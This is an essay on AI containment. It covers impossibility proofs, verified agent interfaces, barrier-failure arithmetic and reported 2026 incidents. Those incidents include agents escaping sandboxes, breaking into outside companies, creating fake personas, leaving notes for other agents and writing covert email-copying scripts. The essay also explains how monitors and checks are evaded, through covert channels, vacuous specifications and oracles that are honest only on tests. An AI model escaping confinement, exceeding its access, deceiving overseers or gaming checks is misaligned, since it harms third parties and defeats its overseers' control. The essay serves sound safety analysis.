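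If depositors trust the system, publishing either "the bank will fail" or "the bank will survive" may make that forecast true. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such forecasts to ordinary software around the predictor. That software must follow explicit rules, so the choice still influences the world, but people can audit how it is made. As a guardrail, the same software uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of specified harms, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

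Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still carry more than a set level of risk. They bound the chance that training produces one:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the possible untrained predictors are grouped by similar training error. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a trillion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ were instead a hundred billion, the bound would be 10 per cent.

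No one has measured either number. The argument for a tiny $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm would require the predictor to understate danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way. If a plot needed 50 particular errors and each had an independent chance of one in ten, the chance of all 50 would be $10^{-50}$. The argument for a modest $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training never rewards such a pattern.

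The risk is harder to rule out if the network develops a goal of its own, perhaps because internal planning helps it to predict. All 50 errors would then have one cause, and multiplying their probabilities would badly understate the risk. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would still need a rare pattern of errors, which would show up as worse predictions or as suspicious reasoning in the explanations the system must write. They concede that beliefs the system can't put into words might escape notice. The guardrail would offer limited protection because it relies on the same predictor's estimates of harm.

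Much of the design is also still a list of requirements. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data labelling must achieve but provide no finished algorithm for it. Their bound doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by missing data, deliberate misuse of accurate answers, or agents built on top of the predictor. For example, a company could ask the predictor which of a thousand actions would bring in the most money, carry out that action and repeat this every day. The combined system would then pursue profit in the outside world, even though the predictor itself would still want nothing.

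## Whether containment can be proved

Training may leave an AI with a goal that its designers never intended, so the people confining it would like a proof that the box will hold regardless of the AI's goal. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that containment is impossible in principle, because it would require solving a problem that Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. Their revised version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, limited the claim to "total containment". The proof is correct, but it establishes much less than either title suggests.

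### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that prints the numbers from 1 to 10, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the program would stop on that input.

Running a program and waiting does not always show whether it will stop. A program that is still going after a year might stop a minute later or never. For example, a short program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and mathematicians have not managed to prove or refute it. Anyone who knew whether this program stops would know whether the conjecture is true.

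Turing's proof starts by supposing that the procedure, $D$, exists. We can then write a program $G$ that reads the text of any program, uses $D$ to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. If $D$ outputs "stops", $G$ runs for ever, and if $D$ outputs "runs for ever", $G$ stops. When $G$ is given its own text, whatever $D$ outputs about $G$ is wrong. The same argument works against any proposed $D$, so the procedure cannot exist.

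*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares $D$ to a library catalogue that states whether each book will ever have a sequel. The catalogue fails as soon as an author looks up her own book and does the opposite of what the entry states.

### A program that does harm only if another one stops

Alfonseca and colleagues split containment into two functions. $\text{Harm}(R, D)$ determines whether running program $R$ on input $D$ would harm people ($D$ here is not Turing's procedure). $\text{Control}(R, D)$ blocks the run if it would cause harm and allows it otherwise. They generously assume that someone has already defined harm in precise code.

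They then construct a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program $T$ and any input $I$, and does two things in order:

1. It runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation, so that this run affects nothing outside.
2. When that run finishes, it carries out an instruction that harms people.

HaltHarm reaches the harmful instruction only if $T$ stops. Therefore

$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{true} \iff T \text{ stops on } I$$

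Anyone with a perfect harm detector could use it to solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program $T$ halts on input $I$, they would check whether the detector classes HaltHarm, a program that runs $T$ on $I$ and then causes harm, as harmful. Turing proved that no procedure can determine whether $T$ halts on $I$ for every $T$ and $I$, so no perfect harm detector exists.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. He tested it for up to a million steps, and every test permitted it. He also proves that, for rules of the form "never do this", someone who watches a program for long enough will catch any violation, but no general method can clear every safe program.

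This argument doesn't depend on how intelligent the program is. $T$ can be a few lines long, and the theorem applies to phone apps as much as to superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident, for practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that such confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

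The extension of the result to superintelligence rests on two assumptions, that the superintelligence can simulate any program and that its language includes an instruction that harms people. The first is reasonable, since ordinary computers can already simulate any program if they have enough memory. A box is meant to make the second false. This is possible even when the first is true, because a computer that can run every possible program may still control only a lamp.

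### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that no single procedure can always finish with a correct answer about whether a given program will cause harm on a given input. Any detector must therefore give a wrong answer, or no answer, in at least one case.

It may still be possible to show that a particular system is safe. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but grants that existing tools can verify a tic-tac-toe program from its source code. Busy beavers, an example Alfonseca and colleagues use, illustrate the difference between the general problem and a particular case. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of a given size for a very simple kind of computer. No general procedure can identify the busy beaver for every size. About 40 candidates with five internal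 states remained unresolved in 2021, but the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the five-state case in 2024.

That success is only mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to inspect a superintelligence. One six-state program runs for more than $10^{36{,}534}$ steps before it stops, and a superintelligence would be far larger. But size and complexity are practical obstacles, and engineers who want a proof about one system might avoid them by building that system to be easy to analyse.

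The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that avoids approving anything harmful by rejecting doubtful cases, including some safe programs. For example, a checker could approve only programs that contain no loops and no harmful instruction. It would always finish and never approve HaltHarm, though it would also reject most useful software. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people would have to accept an error rate that could be arbitrarily small but never zero, but this applies only to a checker that has to decide every case correctly.

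Pérez-Acle shows that some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because any set of rules that takes $n$ bits to write down and never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve some safe program about $n$ bits long. In his simulations of 2.2 million random programs, however, the difficulty came from programs built to cause it rather than from typical ones. A hostile superintelligence could write as many such programs as it liked, but the keepers would refuse to run them. To get anything run, it would have to write programs that the checker could approve.

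The theorem also does not imply that a physical barrier must fail. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A sealed bunker does not count as such a strategy, because it blocks harmless actions too. A superintelligence could therefore be uncontainable in their sense and still never get out. A barrier can work without anyone predicting what the machine will try. The theorem gives no estimate of the chance $q$ that an escape plan succeeds.

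Yampolskiy would probably reply that a box is a temporary measure and that partial safety is not enough when human survival is at stake. This is a serious reason to want more than a box, but it is a judgement about acceptable risk and does not follow from the halting problem.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects to a broader argument based on Rice's theorem. Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Alfonseca and colleagues cite this theorem to argue that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived. Fox argues that the theorem cannot in general be used to determine whether a machine has a trait such as being intelligent, moral or contained, so deciding such questions is not necessarily impossible.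 This objection does not affect the HaltHarm proof, which does not use Rice's theorem. Separately, Rice's theorem seems a poor fit for containment because it covers only what a program computes, while containment also depends on what surrounds the program, as Lampson observed in the 1970s.

### Machines that always stop

Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can check arbitrary AIs and propose building only AIs that are certain to stop. The most common kinds of neural network perform a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations, so they always finish. If the input is $L$ bits long, the keepers could in principle determine whether the network ever produces an unacceptable output by trying all $2^L$ inputs and having a judge program examine every output.

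Checking every possible input would rarely be practical. Melo and colleagues suggest that about $2^{80}$ cases is tractable. A million computers, each checking a trillion inputs per second, would take two weeks to check that many. But 80 bits encode only ten characters of ordinary text, and there are more than $10^{240}$ possible 100-character questions.

A less demanding method is to judge only the outputs the AI actually produces. The judge program examines each output before anyone receives it and replaces an unacceptable one with a fixed harmless reply. The keepers don't have to understand the AI, but they do need a judge that can detect harm. Melo and colleagues call this the main practical difficulty, and Alice faced the same difficulty with designs she could not check.

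The guarantee can also fail when developers run a network in a loop. An AI agent typically runs a language model repeatedly, using each reply to decide what to do next. The series of replies may never end, even though each reply does, and a judge that examines replies one at a time never assesses the whole series.

One remedy is a counter that ends the whole run after a set number of steps. Another is to give the AI a goal in which time becomes ever more expensive:

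$$U(t, s) = R(s) - C(t)$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$, and $C(t)$ is a penalty that rises with running time until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter seems much safer because it works whatever the AI's goal is, while the penalty works only if training produces exactly this goal.

Melo and colleagues admit that stopping does not make an AI safe. If $T$ stops, HaltHarm harms people and then stops too. A time limit makes the question decidable, but Pérez-Acle proves that this may help very little. A checker that is always right about what programs do within the limit must run for almost as long as the limit on some programs. Keepers who wanted to clear an AI for a year's work might therefore need nearly a year to check it.

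### AIs that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He agrees that an exhaustive search could settle whether one fixed, finite machine is safe. But he points out that a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no single procedure can settle such questions for all finite machines. He argues that an AI able to rewrite itself needs this wider guarantee, since nobody knows which configuration it will turn into.

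This reply is weaker against a sealed computer than against a free AI. If the computer's memory is fixed, an AI that rewrites its own code only changes the contents of that memory, and an exhaustive check would cover all possible contents. The wider guarantee becomes necessary if the AI can add hardware, which a working box prevents. The exhaustive check is still infeasible in practice, since a kilobyte of memory has about $10^{2466}$ possible contents. Gumbau Mezquita also shows that even a fixed machine may, in the worst case, take infeasibly long to check.

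He then asks whether a safe system will stay safe. Let $\Phi$ be the rule that turns each program into its next version. If $\Phi$ can turn a safe program into an unsafe one and some further technical conditions hold, no procedure can determine, for every program $x$, whether $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ are either both safe or both unsafe. He concludes that a certificate of safety can last only if the system has stopped changing its behaviour.

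That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which again concerns all programs at once. A heating controller that switches every night between two verified programs never stops changing, yet its owners can certify it permanently. Gumbau Mezquita similarly notes that the theorem need not apply if the designers permit only a small, fixed set of changes. Keepers could also pause the AI after each change so that the new version could not act until they had checked it.

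An AI could also pass every test without ever being safe. Suppose that at stage $t$ the keepers ask questions 0 to $t$, and that the AI answers them all well but would answer question $t+1$ disastrously. If the failure moves one question further at each stage, the tests never reach it. Gumbau Mezquita proves that for any scheme that examines finitely many cases at each stage and approves whatever passes, some sequence of systems can defeat it. As he says, whether a real AI would do this is an empirical question. A superintelligence that could predict the tests might behave this way on purpose, so keepers should at least choose their questions unpredictably.

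He mentions boxing in one sentence, in a list of ways to work within these limits. A box makes the AI a closed oracle with no machinery or external networks, which restricts what it can bring about. The list also includes proof-carrying code, which requires the AI to attach a formal proof of safety to each action. Checking a finished proof is quick, but the AI cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long. He thinks such measures give up some generality, speed or certainty for safety. His paper therefore supports the claim that boxing involves some loss, but it doesn't show that a box must fail, and it doesn't measure the loss.

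### Proving something about the code around the AI

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. Alfonseca and colleagues thought it could not help with superintelligence, because it works only for restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would run any program and take the state of the world as its input. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) leaves the AI unrestricted and verifies the software that carries out its requests. For example, an AI agent usually cannot open a file by itself, so it produces a request and an ordinary program opens the file. People can study that program even if they understand nothing about the AI.

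Suppose an archive gives its AI three permitted actions:

- READ(file) shows the AI a file.
- ADD(x, y) adds two numbers and shows it the result.
- REPORT(text) puts text on the archivist's screen.

The controlling code carries out a READ request only if the file is in a folder called "letters". The archivist wants a proof that the AI never opens the payroll file, which is kept elsewhere. ADD and REPORT open no files, and READ opens only files in "letters". None of the three can alter the code or move a file. So if the AI has not opened the payroll file before a given request, it still has not opened it after that request, and by induction it never will.

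This argument covers every series of requests, however long, because it does not depend on predicting what the AI will ask for. HaltHarm does not undermine it. The AI can run $T$ internally for any length of time and then request the payroll file, but the code will reject the request whether or not $T$ stopped.

Suppose the archive replaces the three actions with RUN(command), which executes any command the AI types. Proving that the payroll file stays closed now requires knowing whether any command could open it. One possible command is "run $T$ on $I$, then open the payroll file", which reaches its second step only if $T$ halts on $I$, so checking every command would require solving the halting problem. The code could reject every command that it cannot analyse, but that would narrow the interface again. Even ADD could bring back the problem if a programmer implemented it by executing whatever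 the AI typed in place of a number.

### The general guarantee

Moon and Varshney state the result for any interface with a fixed set of request types. Let $s_i$ be the state of the controlling code before request $i$, $a_i$ the request, and $e_i$ the effect that the code produces. A policy $\Pi$ specifies which combinations are acceptable. Their theorem guarantees that

$$\Pi(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1}) \text{ holds for every } i \ge 0$$

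for every sequence of requests $a_0, a_1, a_2, \ldots$ that the interface can express. The proof treats the AI as a procedure with no known contents that may return any request of the allowed types. No assumption about its training, goals or intelligence appears anywhere.

The proof compares two models of the controlling code. The first is simple and satisfies the policy whatever the AI requests. The second describes in more detail how the code works. The two start in matching states, and each step of the detailed model matches a step of the simple one with a corresponding effect. The detailed model therefore satisfies the policy too.

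The policy can restrict a series of requests as a whole, because it can refer to the state. A limit of £100 per payment would let an AI make ten thousand payments of £99, totalling £990,000. If the code keeps a running total, a policy can cap the total instead.

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building AI agents, through an interface with four kinds of request. They proved that its controlling code reads files only inside a chosen workspace, uses only approved tools and stops at a fixed number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verified each path through the code in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. The checker makes the proofs more trustworthy, since it can reject a bad proof whoever wrote it. Larger frameworks with dozens of kinds of request remain untested.

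The proof's main appeal in the debate about boxing is that it covers plans nobody has thought of. If the theorem's conditions hold, no plan that needs a forbidden request can succeed.

### When a correct proof is not enough

A specification can be true without providing any protection. In one of Moon and Varshney's tests, the standard template for safety rules did not match the agent's actual behaviour. A language model with access to the agent's code detected the mismatch and left a record in the specification empty. A rule such as "every file on the list is in the workspace" is automatically true if the list is always empty. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification also passed three automatic checks for defects, including one for empty rules. When the language model wrote the safety property without access to the code, it adapted the template to describe the agent's actual behaviour.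 Moon and Varshney conclude that the method needs a further check that each rule applies to something.

The specification must also match the program that runs. The proof covers a mathematical model of PocketFlow's controlling code, but the deployed version is a Python program on an ordinary operating system. Moon and Varshney trust, without proof, both the tool that translates the verified code into Python and a small piece of software that passes on the AI's requests. Their model leaves out timing, simultaneous operations and hardware faults.

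They also assume what they call effect exclusivity, that the AI can affect the outside only through the verified interface. If a technician leaves a network connection open to the AI, the theorem is still true but no longer applies. They therefore recommend putting a sandbox underneath, although sandboxes also have flaws.

An AI can also obey the policy and still use a covert channel, such as the order in which it reads the letters. Pérez-Acle shows that secrecy is harder to certify than a simple prohibition. Secrecy here means that a program's published output must not depend on a secret. No general method can confirm every program that complies with this rule, and none can confirm every program that violates it.

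The policy also cannot distinguish true reports from misleading ones, because REPORT accepts any text, so the archivist may act on a misleading report. Moon and Varshney leave truthfulness, deception and manipulation to other methods. The archive could limit REPORT to a choice of ten catalogue numbers, and the proof would then cover everything the AI can display, but the archivist would still have to decide what to do with the letter the AI picked.

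## Confinement as a safety measure in practice

Even a correct security proof covers only part of a box, so anyone who confines a powerful AI also relies on barriers that might fail. Engineers accept the same risk with aircraft and nuclear reactors. Whether an imperfect box is worth having depends largely on how capable the AI is and whether its operators have the resources to run the box properly.

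### The case for an imperfect box

The Oxford paper *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends boxing a superintelligent oracle, while conceding that it might still talk or trick its way out. Denying an AI access to a factory, for example, removes the many ways it could use the factory to escape. The paper also argues that a safe oracle is easier to build than a safe AI that acts by itself. Communists, libertarians and religious groups would disagree about what an independent AI should do, but they could all agree that an oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately. This makes the goal easier to specify, though not necessarily easier to instil in the AI.

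Defenders of containment add that the keepers set the conditions and can put even a more capable AI at a disadvantage. A chess champion will beat a club player from the normal starting position, but not with only a king against a king and three rooks. Keepers can give the job of talking to the AI to staff who have no power to free it, rotate them so that nobody talks to it for long, and restrict its replies to a dry format. Yudkowsky's role-played games ruled out most of these precautions. The chess comparison assumes that the keepers know every move open to the AI, but computer networks contain undiscovered flaws that it might exploit.

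Even a box that eventually fails can give researchers time, perhaps two years, to study the AI and use its answers in their safety research. An unconfined AI with slightly wrong goals might do irreversible harm in its first week. Some defenders of confinement therefore want it to be the main strategy, with governments enforcing it as they enforce safety rules at nuclear plants. They expect a confined AI to earn enormous sums anyway, for instance by proposing drugs for human trials. The argument about time is convincing for an AI that people can still understand and correct. It is weaker for a superintelligence, because a box that fails without warning may leave researchers no chance to use what they have learned.

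Keepers can study a boxed oracle by checking a sample of its answers. The Oxford paper suggests asking only questions that people could answer themselves given enough time, then picking perhaps a thousand answers at random and checking them thoroughly. The keepers must choose the sample after the oracle has answered, since an oracle that could tell which questions were tests might answer only those honestly. If all thousand answers are right, the overall error rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. But an oracle that lies once in 5,000 answers would have about an 82 per cent chance of passing.

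#### Lessons from nuclear power

Alexey Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, modelled his ideal box on a nuclear power plant, where most of the safety measures prevent a runaway reaction and only a few deal with its aftermath. He proposed four levels of defence:

1. Design the AI so that it fails safely.
2. Limit its abilities, stop it from improving itself, and install circuit breakers that react to the first sign of a treacherous turn.
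3. Isolate it from the outside world.
4. Prepare ways to stop an AI that has already got out.

Boxing in the ordinary sense is only the third level of defence in Turchin's scheme. He relies more on preventing self-improvement, because an AI that never becomes superintelligent may never be able to defeat the other defences. An AI that wants to hide its progress also has fewer ways to improve. For example, if it built a working model of itself, its use of computing power would more than double, and its keepers could notice.

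He also hopes to detect the treacherous turn as it begins. An AI cannot hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them, so the decision itself may be readable, perhaps for as little as a millisecond. This works only if people or monitoring software can read the AI's reasoning. It might also fail if training gradually taught the AI to conceal its aims, because there would then be no moment of decision to detect.

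Limiting how often the AI is used is a simpler precaution. If each question carries a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one is about 90 per cent over a thousand questions but only 37 per cent over 10,000. Turchin suggests, for example, asking the AI for a program that searches for life-extending drugs instead of consulting it about every drug. The keepers would then use the AI only once, but they would be running a program written by an AI they do not trust.

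He estimates that more than 50 confinement measures could, with fairly high probability, contain an AI of human ability if the measures fail independently. He doesn't expect them to contain a superintelligence, and treats boxing as a way to avoid creating one.

### How much three barriers protect

Suppose a box has a software sandbox, a filter on its network connection and a person who reviews everything the AI sends. Suppose also that each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand.

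A shared flaw changes this calculation. Let $s$ be the chance that a single flaw defeats every barrier at once, and let $p'$ be the chance that each barrier fails when there is no such flaw. Then

$$P(\text{all three fail}) = s + (1-s)\,p'^{\,3}$$

If three barriers each fail one time in ten, and a shared flaw defeats all of them at once with probability $s$ = 2 per cent, then each barrier's chance of failing when the flaw is absent, $p'$, is about 8.2 per cent. All three fail together about 2.1 per cent of the time, some twenty times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A fourth barrier with the same flaw would lower the figure only to 2.0 per cent. The flaw might be an administrator password that unlocks every barrier, or a tired team that looks after them all.

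The failure rates also depend on the attacker. A barrier that stops nine in ten human intruders may stop only half of a more capable AI's attempts. Three independent barriers would then all fail 12.5 per cent of the time. If the AI defeats each barrier 90 per cent of the time, all three fail 73 per cent of the time.

Even when the barriers are independent, the one-in-a-thousand figure holds only if the AI gets a single try at each. Suppose instead that it can attack them one at a time and keep whatever progress it makes. On each attempt, it gets past the current barrier with probability 0.1, its keepers catch and stop it with probability $h$, and otherwise it tries again. It then eventually passes each barrier it reaches with probability $0.1/(0.1+h)$, and passes all three with probability $(0.1/(0.1+h))^3$.

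| Chance per attempt that the keepers stop the AI | Chance that it passes all three barriers |
|---|---|
| 0.9 (they catch every failed attempt) | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 12.5% |
| 0.01 | 75% |

Three barriers that nobody monitors give very little protection against an AI that keeps trying to get past them. Spending money on detecting failed attempts may improve safety more than spending it on another barrier.

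### The case against relying on a box

The most serious objection is that boxes work best on the systems that pose the least danger. Turchin accepts this, since he expects confinement to fail eventually. In his summary of Yampolskiy's work, heavy containment is meant to hold a superintelligence and light containment only a limited AI, while researchers with limited money will sensibly choose something in between. This compromise has some chance of stopping an advanced AI, but nobody knows how large. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked at a conference in November 2026 how people can keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves.

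Boxes may also make people careless. If a box cuts the chance of harm tenfold, but its owners feel safe enough to run an AI that is twenty times as dangerous, the risk doubles. In *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson writes that an executive developing self-improving AI had recently reassured her that the work took place in a sandbox. A period without incidents can add to the false confidence, since an AI with a reason to wait would also cause none.

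Yudkowsky and Soares think the debate over boxing has become "quaint" because developers will not confine their AIs at all. An AI that can read a customer's email and browse the web earns more than one that can't, so companies connect their systems to as much as they can. There are soon far too many interactions for people to monitor. They argue that if one company did keep its AI tightly confined, an AI built by someone more reckless would gain control of the future.

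Anthropic describes a similar pressure inside a company in *How we contain Claude across products*. It says that a year earlier its staff would have rejected out of hand the idea of giving its assistant Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access has since become routine. The company thinks that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while growing access increases the damage a failure could do. It also argues that the benefits lost by not using such agents eventually strongly favour using them, provided that the products can be made safe.

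Risk can rise even when the failure rate falls. If the chance of failure falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 while the possible damage grows from £1 million to £50 million, the expected loss rises from £1,000 to £5,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the agent earns, which the company knows, and on who would bear the loss, which may be someone outside the company.

### The incidents of 2026

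In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had gained access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In the more serious breach, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet from an environment meant to keep them off it, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also took over parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they reached four other outside services.

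The dates come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents on a service that separate sandboxes share |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team observes agents using the message board and the internet |
| 4 to 5 July | Agent activity crashes the shared service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
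| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and agents regain access to the internet |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts the investigation that uncovers the agents' activity |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The alert that exposed what the agents were doing came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) likewise reports that staff did not notice for weeks. That slightly understates the lapse, because one team had seen some of the behaviour in May. The people who handled the crash in July did not know how much it mattered, so they repaired the service and let the evaluations continue.

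OpenAI blames both the barriers and the way it used them. The agents used previously unknown flaws to defeat a sandbox that the company had tested. OpenAI had also run the evaluation without many of the safeguards it applies to its public products, and without the software that monitors its models' written reasoning. It estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. In later tests of the same kind, the standard ChatGPT setup reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. Even so, a system that misbehaves in one run in 10,000 would do so about 100 times in a million runs.

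OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for slowing development that summer: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training runs on hold for longer.

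OpenAI paused frontier model training again after 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

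Anthropic's three cases were different. Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that the company blamed human error involving an evaluation partner. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* explains that in some of that summer's incidents, configuration errors left internet access open to models whose developers had told them they were in a simulation. A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is simulated is dangerous, but it hasn't tried to leave its box. Such cases are better evidence of how competently people confined the AI than of whether it wanted to escape.

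Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported in August that agents powered by both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during a safety evaluation run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute said that agents had created fake personas to gain improper access to real people and companies. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reported that in late October, agents built on Google's Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly reached a real organisation's website despite restrictions set by the researchers testing them.

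Most of this record comes from the companies themselves. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that their explanations were plausible but that the public could not fully verify them. He commended them for publishing anything, since they could have kept quiet. OpenAI did involve outside organisations. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its findings, and METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour. Even so, the number of known incidents depends partly on who looks and who reports, so a company with more known incidents doesn't necessarily have weaker confinement.

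### Bad construction or weakening walls

One explanation for the incidents is that the sandboxes were badly built or badly run. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder argues that many sandboxes are easy to leave because they lack ordinary protections such as separated privileges, and that a properly configured one would have changed the outcome. He has a commercial interest in this view, but parts of OpenAI's account support it. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, also criticizes OpenAI for rebuilding the damaged service after the crash without patching a flaw that had been public for weeks.

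The Coder article recommends a scoring scheme for judging sandboxes, published in March 2026. It rates the strength of each of seven layers, including the network boundary and the handling of passwords, from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means nothing enforces the rule, and 1 means the confined program could ignore it. At 2, the program cannot get around the rule from inside, but an operator could change the settings. At 3, the core of the operating system enforces the rule irreversibly, and at 4, the limit is built into the structure. Limits that score 4 resemble the "dumb" precautions recommended for oracles, since an AI cannot misuse a connection that does not exist. However, a score for each layer would not show whether several layers share a flaw.

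The other explanation is that software walls weaken as AI becomes more capable. A sandbox is a program written by people, so it contains mistakes, and Olson compares the AI inside it to a prisoner who specialises in picking locks. In July, OpenAI reported that its earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, whereas a newer model often kept trying. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) drew attention to a test of GPT-5.6-Cyber that led to the conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, is no longer enough to contain a capable agent.

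The tests that OpenAI ran during its September pause are the best evidence for this explanation, because they came after months of strengthening the confinement. The company had teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from virtual machines, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says they found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden their activity from its monitors. If so, agents could still escape, and the company was relying on monitoring to catch them.

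A badly built sandbox and a more persistent agent can both contribute to the same escape. Suppose a sandbox has a thousand settings and one of them is wrong. An agent that tries ten at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding the mistake, while one that tries them all is certain to find it. The mistake is there in both cases, but it hardly matters until the agent becomes more persistent. Researchers could separate the two effects by testing several generations of models in the same sandbox, then testing one model in sandboxes of different quality.

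Developers can also reduce the number of attacks on a box instead of strengthening it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July evaluation, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An agent facing a task that may be impossible has little to do except look for another way to get the answer. OpenAI now trains its models to stop or ask for help in this situation. An agent that readily gives up would attack its box much less often, but this training would not protect against an AI that only pretended to give up.

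### Do developers box their systems now?

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that companies do not give AIs internet access during training but do train them on computers connected to the internet. OpenAI has since allowed some of its models live internet access during training, and later removed it for all of its most advanced ones. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's announcement of 23 October, which describes an "offline world" of stored web pages where models can practise searching and using applications without touching real sites. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* reports that Anthropic had begun to limit its newest models' access to the live internet about two weeks earlier.

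OpenAI's decision to cut off internet access during frontier model training means the blanket prediction that developers won't box their systems was wrong about training, at least for now. But OpenAI made that decision only after its agents had broken into another company, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". This shows that a public failure can overcome commercial pressure for a while, but it is poor evidence that a developer would accept such a restriction without one. A breakout by a superintelligence might not leave anyone the chance to improve the box.

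An offline world is also less strict than an air gap, which physically separates a system from every outside network. Olson thinks an air gap would almost certainly have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. She adds that it is expensive, slows research and may make it harder to learn how a model would behave in the real world. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who says companies would have to station research teams at data centres around the world. He doubts the extra security would justify the cost. That may be right for the models of 2026, but the extra security would be worth more for a system whose escape people could not reverse.

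Deployed systems are much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares described. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains how the company confines Codex, an agent that runs commands on customers' own computers. With one built-in setting, Codex can change files in its project folder but has no network access. It can still read much of the rest of the machine, including files containing passwords for other services, because stricter limits would break many ordinary programming tasks. Customers can allow network access if a job needs it. OpenAI acknowledges that the agent could still do harm within these limits and relies partly on the agent's training to prevent this.

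A sandbox offers little protection when the harmful act uses access the agent is supposed to have. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times, the agent never ran them. An agent that handles email needs permission to send messages, so its operators can block this kind of copying only by checking each message's content and recipient.

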